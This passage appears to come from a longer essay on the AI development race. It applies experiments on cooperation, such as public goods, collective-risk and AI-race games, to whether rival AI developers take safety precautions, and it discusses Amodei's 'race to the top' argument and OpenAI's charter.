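Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, measured altruism and parochialism separately. Altruism was how much of their own money people would give up for a member of their group. Parochialism was how far they favoured a member of their group over an outsider when their own money was not involved. Among 193 football fans and 425 American Democrats and Republicans, people high in both traits contributed most to the harmful pool. This does not mean that kind people are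 the problem, because in four of the five studies more altruistic people tended to be less parochial. The two traits, with age and gender, explained only 12 percent of the variation in harmful contributions among the fans and 4 percent among the Americans.

*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* seems to contradict this, since generous participants favoured their own group more than selfish ones did. The method may explain part of this difference, because a selfish person who gives nothing to anybody can't give less to outsiders and so looks impartial. Böhm and colleagues separated selfishness from impartiality to avoid this problem.

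They also found that the same person was slightly more parochial towards groups she saw as more in conflict with her own. If this holds for AI developers, constant talk of a race could make them a little less willing to help each other. None of these games included a disaster that would hurt both sides, so they provide evidence about motives but very little about precautions.

### When winning looks like the safe choice

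Concern for humanity can also raise enmity if a developer expects a rival to misuse its victory. Suppose she values the future at 100 if her laboratory builds powerful AI safely, 20 if the rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Her enmity is (100 − 20)/100, or 0.8, even though she has no ill will toward the rival. That number depends on her belief about the rival, which could be wrong.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat held such a belief about the atomic bomb. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 he realised a chain reaction might be possible and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and by their account this set off Britain's bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but left after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated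 the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. Most of his colleagues stayed. Although fear of a German bomb had helped to start the work, the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July.

Similar reasoning appears at the founding of OpenAI. In an email that later became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in May 2015 that he doubted humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, they and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory meant to benefit humanity.

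Anthropic's founders had a related reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic was meant to be a middle way. In *The Race to What?*, the newsletter writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. An altruist should answer these questions before she races, because her enmity depends on the answers.

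### Can a careful leader raise everyone's standards?

The defence of joining the race is that a careful company can change how the others behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

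The objection is that a careful company adds another competitor to the race. Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better standards. He thinks those standards are still far too low, and that a company could promote them from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less well than leading.

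The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much the defence requires. With five teams, full enmity, µ at 1 and no information about capability, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Adding a sixth team that behaves like the rest raises the chance to 83 percent. If the sixth team insists on full precautions instead, it wins only when its capability exceeds every rival's by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, which happens about once in 94,000 races. A careful team therefore can't do much good by winning and has to do good by changing the others. To cancel the harm of joining as an ordinary sixth team, for example, it would have to lower everyone's enmity by a sixth.

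Amodei's recruiting story is evidence that some influence exists, but he heads the company that the story makes look good, and interest in a practice isn't the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real and usually good, though he worries that applicants may praise a practice because they want the job. The evidence would be stronger if rivals had adopted burdensome precautions soon after Anthropic did, had not already been planning them, and kept them when they became inconvenient. Even then, the benefit would have to outweigh any danger from the faster race.

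### Telling concern for everyone from concern to win

A developer who cares about the shared outcome and one who cares about winning will both say they want AI to go well, but they should behave differently when they could help a rival become safer without giving up much themselves. The developer who cares about the shared outcome will pass on a safety technique or a warning about a dangerous fault, even to a competitor it dislikes. Refraining from sabotage is much weaker evidence of good intentions, since most of the football fans refrained from harming even their worst enemies.

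A company that races only because a reckless rival is close behind should slow down if that rival falls back or becomes more careful. The company can make this easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would change its plans. If the rival is no longer a threat and the company finds a new one, or a new reason to hurry, the original threat was probably not why it was racing.

Support for a general slowdown is harder to interpret, because a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Someone who cared only about winning could support that. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Dave Karpf, 2026)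 points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither point shows that Amodei is insincere. His offer to admit outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to do the same is better evidence of his motives, because Anthropic would bear that burden alone.

The hardest test of a developer's good intentions is whether it would let a careful rival win. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Few promises would lower enmity more if rivals believed them. But OpenAI would presumably judge whether the other project was careful enough, and a company that trusts only itself would never decide that a rival qualified.

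## Estimating how much norms, trust and communication change cooperation

A promise like OpenAI's is hard to test, because the situation it covers may never arise. In a laboratory, researchers can give people a reason to cheat and see whether they do. They have run such experiments since the 1950s, and the results give a rough idea of how much norms, trust and talking change behaviour.

The standard test is the public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each, which they can later exchange for money. Each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, no matter who put it there. A player who contributes a token instead of keeping it therefore gets back only 0.4 tokens, while the group as a whole gets 1.6.

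| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping all her tokens than by contributing them all. But if all four keep everything, they get 20 each, instead of the 32 each they would get if they all contributed everything.

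### Why contributions decline

When people play this game for several rounds, they usually contribute a fair amount at first and then less and less. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, looked for the reason in an experiment with 44 students in Zurich. Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give, then filled in a table showing how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In each group, the throw of a die picked one student whose table would count, so everyone had a reason to fill it in honestly. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

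Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of these 22 matched the others exactly, and most of the remaining 18 tended to give a little less. Another 13 students gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The last three fitted none of these patterns.

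Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains the decline. Suppose three players each give 10 tokens in the first round and a fourth always gives nothing. If the three match the average of what the others gave in the previous round, they each give 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 2 in the fifth. Contributions can fall even without a free rider. If four players start at 10 tokens and each gives 10 percent less than the others gave in the previous round, they each give 3.9 by the tenth. AI developers who all meant to keep up with each other's precautions could lower them in the same way, especially if each saw its own efforts more clearly than its rivals'. Strong cooperation in the first year would therefore be poor evidence that a norm will last.

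Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and that free riding was frequent. Very few people gave generously regardless of what others did. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of conditional cooperators as Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Switzerland, although the other types were distributed differently.

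Some apparent conditional cooperation may be confusion. When people played against computers, so that nobody else could benefit from their contributions, about half still looked like conditional cooperators. But confusion is unlikely to explain all of it. In another experiment, which varied the payoffs, about a quarter of the players were strong conditional cooperators, and they matched others' contributions only when this made the group better off. Confused players would be unlikely to make that distinction.

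### Concern for others

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled studies of how cooperation relates to the weight people give to others' payoffs compared with their own. The correlation was 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.39 when the money was imaginary and 0.23 when players earned real money.

If half of all people cooperate, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65 percent of the more concerned half cooperate, compared with 35 percent of the less concerned half, a gap of 30 percentage points. With the real-money correlation of 0.23, the gap is 23 points.

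The 23-point gap between more and less concerned people is substantial, but a campaign to make people more concerned would have a much smaller effect. Suppose it moved one in five of the less concerned half, or 10 percent of everyone, into the more concerned group. Even if concern caused the whole gap, overall cooperation would rise from 50 to just 52.3 percent. Concern probably isn't the only cause, because people who care more about others also tend to expect more cooperation from them, and this expectation may explain part of the gap.

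### Trust

Of these factors, expecting a partner to cooperate has the largest correlation with cooperating oneself. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 147 estimates of this link and found an average correlation of 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.62). On the same assumptions as before, 79 percent of the more trusting half would cooperate, compared with 21 percent of the less trusting half.

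Across 65 estimates, a general belief that people are trustworthy had only a small to moderate correlation with cooperation. If AI developers are similar, asking each company what it expects each rival to do would reveal more about whether they will cooperate than surveying how trusting their staff are.

Making people trust each other may not raise cooperation by 58 points, because in 75 of the estimates researchers asked about expectations after the players had chosen, and in only 38 did they ask beforehand. A player who has just cheated her partner has an obvious motive to say that she expected the partner to cheat. She may also have assumed all along that other people are like her, in which case her choice explains her expectation as much as the reverse.

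The tables that the Zurich students filled in are better evidence of cause, because they show how much the same person would give as others gave more, and they imply a smaller effect. If the 22 conditional cooperators and the six students who matched up to a point had all matched others fully, raising the others' contributions from 0 to 10 tokens would have raised the average contribution by about 6 tokens. Most conditional cooperators gave less than a full match, so the real figure is probably lower. The other students included 13 who gave nothing, however much others gave.

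Balliet and Van Lange found that trust was more closely linked to cooperation when players' interests conflicted more sharply. They measured conflict in the prisoner's dilemma by dividing each player's gain from mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection by the gap between a player's best and worst outcomes. A lower number means more conflict. For the two AI laboratories in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the number is (3 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 0.5. A version for larger groups gives (32 − 20)/(44 − 8), or 0.33, for the public goods game. People also expect less cooperation in games with more conflict, so trust seems to matter most in situations where people are less likely to trust each other.

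### Talking, and what the game is called

Communication greatly increases cooperation in experiments that let some groups talk and not others. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) reports an average effect of *d* = 1.01 across 45 estimates. Here *d* is the difference in average cooperation between the two kinds of group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. A *d* of 1 means that the average person in a group that could talk cooperated more than about 84 percent of the people in groups that couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face talk and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups.

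Talk can raise cooperation even when nothing forces people to keep their promises. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues that it does so by bringing social norms into play, and that a stronger sense of belonging to a group is not the main reason. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tested several explanations in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*. Face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attribute roughly 74 percent of the rise to players judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. This could fit Bicchieri's account, because people who follow a norm only if others do need to know who else will follow it. It also suggests that talk works largely by helping willing people find each other. If one AI developer had no intention of cooperating, a meeting with other developers might do little except make this clear to them.

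Public promises can also reduce cooperation. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni let strangers make public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication didn't help, and cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to their actions. AI companies communicate with each other largely through published documents and public commitments, so the estimate for face-to-face talk is probably too high for them.

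Even the name of a game can change how much people cooperate. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students, and then Israeli pilots, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". According to Mitchell Hamline School of Law's *Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), players were far less likely to cooperate under the Wall Street name. The name affected cooperation both in the first round and over the whole game, and the effect was much larger than expected by people who had been asked to predict the players' behaviour. Their predictions were based on the players' reputations and failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors.

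Two experiments are weak evidence of how much AI developers would change if people stopped calling their competition a race. But broader evidence supports the idea that wording matters. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995), an analysis of 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments, found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results. The model did not account for the content of the instructions, which influenced players, and it predicted the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes.

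### Rewards and punishments

In one version of the public goods game, players see what each member contributed and can then pay to reduce another member's earnings. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily, and more so the further they fall below the group's standard, although selfish players would never pay for a punishment that brings them no material benefit. The effect on cooperation was very large. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, calculated it as 1.65 standard deviations when the same players stayed together and 1.35 when groups changed every round.

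Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange found unusually strong effects of punishment and rewards on cooperation. Punishment had an average effect of 0.70 across 154 estimates (95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 0.80), and rewards had an average effect of 0.51 across 33 estimates (0.31 to 0.70). The difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The narrow interval for punishment describes the average and can give a false sense of certainty about any particular case. The studies varied so much that the expected range for a new one ran from −0.18 to 1.58, so punishment could do nothing in the next setting or even reduce cooperation. A few conditions made a large difference:

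- **Repetition.** Punishment had an effect of 0.87 in repeated games and 0.32 in games played once. Rewards went from 0.81 to 0.16, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the race to powerful AI is short, the lower figures are the more relevant ones.
- **Real money.** The effect of punishment was 0.74 when players earned real money and 0.31 when they made imaginary decisions.
- **Who punishes.** Punishment by fellow players worked better than fines from the experimenter, 0.78 against 0.55. But fellow players usually had to pay to punish, and the difference disappeared once the analysis took this cost into account. This is mildly encouraging for regulators, because it suggests that a penalty doesn't have to come from a peer to work.

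Punishment can raise cooperation and still leave a group worse off. In many experiments, a player can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else, which loses the group 4 in total. Each extra token in the pot gains the group only 0.6, so each such punishment must bring in about seven extra tokens to make up for the loss. Deterring a player from keeping all 20 tokens takes a fine of more than 12. The others would have to be ready to spend more than 4 tokens between them to impose it, and each would prefer someone else to pay.

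Weak penalties can lead to less cooperation than no penalty. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange cite experiments by Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) in which people seemed to treat a choice as a business decision instead of an ethical one when there was a penalty. In two of them, penalties lowered cooperation by 0.43 and 0.67 standard deviations. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the participants weren't playing for money and penalties raised cooperation in a later comparison in the same series. But a company could come to see a small fine for skipping safety tests as the price of skipping them.

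### Where people punish cooperators

Everything so far assumes that people punish those who give little. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied the public goods game with punishment in 16 groups of participants around the world. In some groups, players punished those who gave a lot as much as those who gave little. Herrmann and his colleagues called this antisocial punishment, and in several places it was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment.

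Here is the effect of punishment on cooperation in some of the 16 groups, as Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange calculated it.

| Country | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Australia | 2.14 |
| South Korea | 1.64 |
| United States | 1.36 |
| China | 1.23 |
| Russia | 0.39 |
| Ukraine | 0.08 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.15 |
| Greece | −0.16 |

Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. One interpretation is that punishment works when people already agree on what deserves it. Where they don't, a contributor who is fined may see the fine as an attack and retaliate. But a comparison of 16 groups can't separate the effect of civic norms from the effects of other differences between countries. *Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024), which covers 1,126 experiments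 and 51 countries, also finds only a correlation, between effective government and more pro-social behaviour.

Companies in the United States and China lead the AI race, and the similar results for the two countries suggest that neither population is especially resistant to enforcement. But participants played with people from their own country, so the results don't show how Americans would respond to a penalty from China, or how Chinese people would respond to one from the United States.

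In AI, antisocial punishment might mean that when a company admits a safety problem, its rivals use the admission to win its customers. Under a scheme that exposes companies to criticism, they could then learn to hide their problems. If this were happening, we would see the companies that disclose the most suffer the most.

### How the levers compare

The table puts the estimates on a common scale. Its last column converts each average into the gap in cooperation between people with more and less of a factor, or with and without it. This again assumes that half of people cooperate overall. A *d* converts to a correlation of *d*/√(*d*² + 4), and the gap in percentage points is 100 times the correlation.

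| Lever | Average effect | Uncertainty or variation | What researchers compared | Rough gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | *r* = 0.30 | 0.23 with real money, 0.39 without | People who differ in concern | 30 points |
| Expecting the partner to cooperate | *r* = 0.58 (147 estimates) | 0.54 to 0.62 | People who differ in expectations | 58 points |
| Communication | *d* = 1.01 (45 estimates) | 0.46 written, 1.21 face to face | Groups with and without it | 45 points |
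| Punishment | *d* = 0.70 (154 estimates) | 0.60 to 0.80 | Groups with and without it | 33 points |
| Reward | *d* = 0.51 (33 estimates) | 0.31 to 0.70 | Groups with and without it | 25 points |
| Name of the game | No pooled estimate | Larger than observers predicted | The same game under two names | – |

The conversion is crude, but it gives 52 points for face-to-face talk, close to the 56 that He and colleagues measured directly. Trust has the largest gap and communication the second largest, but the evidence that communication causes cooperation is stronger, because researchers decided which groups could talk. AI developers also can't be given trust directly. They have to build it, for example by talking to each other and checking each other's conduct.

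### From students to companies and states

The stakes in these games are tiny. The Zurich students earned about $21 each, while an AI company that falls behind could lose billions. Going from imaginary to real money weakened the link between concern and cooperation and strengthened the effect of punishment. If both trends continued at higher stakes, goodwill would matter less in the AI race and penalties would matter more. But the trends may not hold at stakes so much higher, and Sally's finding is a reason not to assume that bigger stakes make people more selfish.

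The players are also mostly individuals who decide for themselves. Only 20 of the 212 estimates that Balliet and Van Lange collected came from games between groups, and the link between trust and cooperation was weaker in those games. An AI company has investors, a board and staff who may disagree about what its rivals will do. Even if two chief executives trust each other, neither can be sure that the other's board will agree to cooperate.

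Newer research makes it easier to look for studies that more closely match AI development. *The Cooperation Databank* holds 2,636 studies from 78 societies, with 356,283 participants, and lets anyone select studies by their features and analyze them. An analyst interested in AI could, for example, select repeated games between groups with written communication instead of relying on an average across all studies. *Institutions and Cooperation*, by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, similarly examined nine structural features of these games, comparing cooperation across 2,340 samples. Such comparisons can mislead if studies that share one feature also share others. If researchers who use larger groups also tend to pay participants less, an apparent effect of group size could really be an effect of money.

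For now, the estimate for written messages is a more cautious starting point for AI than the estimate for face-to-face talk. Its *d* of 0.46 converts to a gap of about 22 percentage points, so in the chain from concern to disaster, 22 percent of decisions would change instead of the 40 percent assumed earlier. If we still assume that half of the changed decisions produce real precautions and that those precautions cut the danger by 20 percent, the overall reduction would be 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 2 percent.

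## Testing the estimate where failure is catastrophic or a rival is racing

The 2 percent estimate is based on games in which a group that fails to cooperate only misses out on extra money. People may behave differently when failure would ruin everyone, or when a rival is about to beat them to a prize. Experimenters have studied both situations.

### Reaching a shared target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the collective-risk game. Students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each, and could each pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. They kept whatever they had left if the account reached €120, but risked losing all of it if the account fell short. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

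| Chance of losing everything after a miss | Average earnings of a player who gives nothing in a failing group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. At 10 percent risk, a group does better by giving nothing, so those ten failures should not be counted as failures of cooperation. The 90 percent row is more worrying because half the groups narrowly missed the target even though success was worth five times as much as failure.

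At 90 percent risk, this is close to an assurance game. If the other five players have each given €20, the sixth should give €20 too, because she then keeps €20 for certain instead of having a one in ten chance of keeping €40. But each player would also like the others to pay a little more than their share, and if several players hold back, the group can fall just short. These players knew the exact odds. So even if every AI developer accepted the same high estimate of the danger, they might fail to act on it together.

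Communication seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups in a similar game did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the groups were culturally mixed. The messages helped cooperative players keep investing after their group had fallen behind, but didn't change the behavior of genuine free riders.

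### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike Milinski's players, who knew how much they had to pay to be safe, AI developers don't know how much precaution is enough. Two further experiments suggest that this uncertainty could matter more than how bad the disaster would be.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

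The fair share is 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. If the other nine players buy 135 chips between them, the tenth can save 95 cents by buying 14 chips instead of 15, but she then loses €15. She has no reason to cheat if she expects the others to buy their share, so the game is an assurance game when the players know the threshold.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the chip also pays her 5 cents, but by this stage chips cost €1 each. The ten players together gain €2 from each chip, so everyone would be better off if the group bought all 200. But each player would rather leave the expensive ones to the others, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

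| What the players didn't know | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was uncertain | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Groups fared disastrously when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In each of the two groups that failed under full certainty, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

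The pledges are especially relevant to AI companies. When players knew the threshold, they pledged 14.7 chips on average and bought about 15. When only the threshold was uncertain, they pledged 15.8 but bought fewer than 8, and 82 percent bought less than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent under certainty. Players said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get others to contribute. Every group could make pledges, so the experiment doesn't measure how much pledging helps. But it does show that whether similar people keep the same kind of pledge can depend on the game. A developer's record of keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence that it will keep one when it could gain by breaking it.

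### How much uncertainty is too much

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold should make cooperation collapse. If the range of possible thresholds is *R* chips wide, the last chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*. It is worth buying if the expected loss it prevents, 15/*R*, is at least 0.95, the price of an expensive chip minus the 5 cents it pays back. Cooperation should therefore be stable when *R* is below 15.8 and collapse when *R* is higher.

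| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

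Better knowledge made players more likely to keep their pledges well before it made them safe. When the range in which the danger point could lie shrank from 100 chips to 20, the share of players who kept their pledges tripled, but every group still failed. If AI works similarly, research that narrows down where the danger lies could make companies visibly more cooperative without making anybody safer. Observers would therefore have to compare what developers do with what safety requires, as well as with what they promised.

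The same formula offers some hope, because the dividing line is the loss divided by 0.95 and so moves outwards as the loss grows. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would be at about 158 chips, and the players would be in an assurance game even with the widest range in the table. Developers who thought a disaster would be far worse than the cost of their precautions might therefore cooperate without knowing exactly where the danger begins. But Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test losses that large, and a company might not count all the harm from a catastrophe as its own loss.

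Players' chips also add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. But if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, other developers' precautions can't make up for its carelessness.

### Measuring a norm for thirty days

None of these experiments measured norms. A group that reaches its target may be following a norm, or its members may want to keep their money. To separate the two explanations, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, asked 286 people in Spain every day for four weeks what they expected of each other.

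Participants played one round a day, in groups of six that changed daily. Each received 100 points and decided how many to give up. If the group gave up 300 in total, members kept the rest of their points. Otherwise they had a 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything from that day. Giving 50 points and succeeding was better on average than giving nothing and failing, by only 10 points at 60 percent risk but by 40 at 90 percent.

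The measures followed Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. Each day participants said how much they thought people ought to give, how much they expected the others in their group to give, and how much they thought the others believed people ought to give. They earned money for guessing the last two correctly, which gave them a reason to report what they really expected instead of what sounded good.

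Both kinds of expectation predicted behaviour. Participants who expected the others to give one point more gave about 0.6 points more themselves, and those who thought the others believed it right to give one point more gave about 0.5 points more. Together, the two expectations explained 22 percent of the variation in contributions. Adding participants' own views of what was right raised this to 31 percent. Personality, concern for others, attitude to risk and background characteristics such as age and politics added only 4 percentage points. This fits Bicchieri's view that expectations are the better guide to conduct.

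As in the earlier studies of trust, behaviour could also have shaped the expectations. To deal with this, Szekely and colleagues asked participants how much they would give in each of four situations, and did so on eight of the days. Participants' answer for the situation that matched their actual group determined a further payment.

| Average contribution | Most think one should give less than 50 | Most think one should give at least 50 |
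|---|---|---|
| **Most give less than 50** | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| **Most give at least 50** | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Compared with the condition with the lowest contributions, changing what others did raised contributions by about 10 points, and changing what others approved of raised them by about 15. Changing both raised them by 18, about half of what people gave at first. Approval mattered even though it didn't affect anyone's earnings. On the last day, participants could pay to reduce someone else's points, and they punished low contributors almost three times as heavily as people who had given 50.

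Like the Zurich students' tables, these answers are better evidence of cause than a comparison between different people. But seeing the four situations side by side may have prompted people to vary their answers. The size of the effect also depends on switching from one clear majority to another, a far bigger change than most campaigns or industry statements produce.

People also responded to expectations in very different ways. About 37 percent hardly changed their contribution. Another 27 percent gave less when others gave more, which makes sense if the aim is to reach a fixed total without waste. The remaining 37 percent responded mainly to what others did, what others approved of, or both. Telling AI developers that most rivals already take a certain precaution could therefore lead some to relax, especially if they think the industry is now safe enough.

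### What higher risk did to the norms

Szekely and colleagues scored the strength of a group's norm by multiplying three measures: how closely members' expectations agree with each other, how accurate those expectations are, and how narrow a range of acceptable contributions they point to. The score doesn't depend on which contribution the norm requires. Random answers would score about 0.42.

| | 60% risk | 90% risk |
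|---|---|---|
| Norm strength | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average contribution | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Groups that reached the target | 48% | 75% |

The average contribution rose by about 4 points, but the share of successful groups rose by 27 percentage points. The target required 50 points each, so a small increase was enough for many groups to reach it. The earlier estimate multiplies average effects on decisions, precautions and danger, so it would miss a jump like this. A modest norm could reduce the danger by much more than 2 percent if AI developers are just short of some vital level of precaution, but by almost nothing if they are far below that level or already above it.

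Higher risk strengthens the norm, but it also gives people a selfish reason to contribute. Groups with stronger norms reached the target more often, but Szekely and colleagues didn't change the norm in real rounds while holding the risk constant. So we can't tell how much of the 27-point gain came from norms and how much from fear of losing money.

Szekely and colleagues also changed the risk halfway through. When it rose from 60 to 90 percent, contributions immediately went up to the level of the group that had started at 90. When it fell, contributions came down slowly, from 49.3 on the first day after the change. They took the slow decline as a sign that a strong norm can outlast the danger that produced it. The evidence was thin, however, because the order of the risks wasn't the only difference between the groups. Everyone who began with high risk played in June, and everyone who began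 with low risk played in September.

### The repeat during Covid-19

In June 2020, when Spain required masks and limited access to public places, the same experiment was run again with 293 new participants from the same Spanish population. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) expected living through a pandemic to make people more cooperative.

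The average contribution barely changed, going from 49.6 to 50.4, which could easily be chance. The share of groups reaching the target went from 62 to 63 percent, and norm strength rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. One reason may be that contributions above 50 are wasted, so groups that were already successful had no room to improve. Another may be that fear of one danger doesn't make people cooperate against a different one. If so, general public alarm about AI wouldn't make developers follow a particular safety rule unless the rule was clearly related to the danger.

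Most of the findings about norms held up. Contributions in the four situations were about 31, 42, 49 and 49, close to the earlier figures, and the same types of people appeared in similar proportions. Higher risk was again associated with more success, whichever risk level came first.

The norms did not last. When the risk fell from 90 to 60 percent, contributions dropped immediately to 45.2, below the 50.0 of people who had started at 60 percent. Only 31 percent of groups reached the target after the risk fell, compared with 62 percent of groups that started at 60 percent. Vriens and colleagues suggest that people had learned from the pandemic to relax when a danger recedes, but they had no data to test this.

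The two experiments give little support to the hope that a safety norm formed during a scare will outlast it. An AI industry that tightened its rules after an accident might loosen them once a few quiet years had made another accident seem unlikely. A good test would be whether companies keep paying for the new precautions after the public and regulators have stopped asking about them.

### An AI race in the laboratory

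Nobody in these games could win by being careless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a race instead. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

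Unsafe also paid more in each round.

| Points per round (row player, column player) | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent if she had chosen it in every round.

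Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both cases. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

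People chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, when the maximum was 10 percent. But the researchers added this condition after seeing the first results and ran it later with a different mix of people. About 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

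### Copying an unsafe rival

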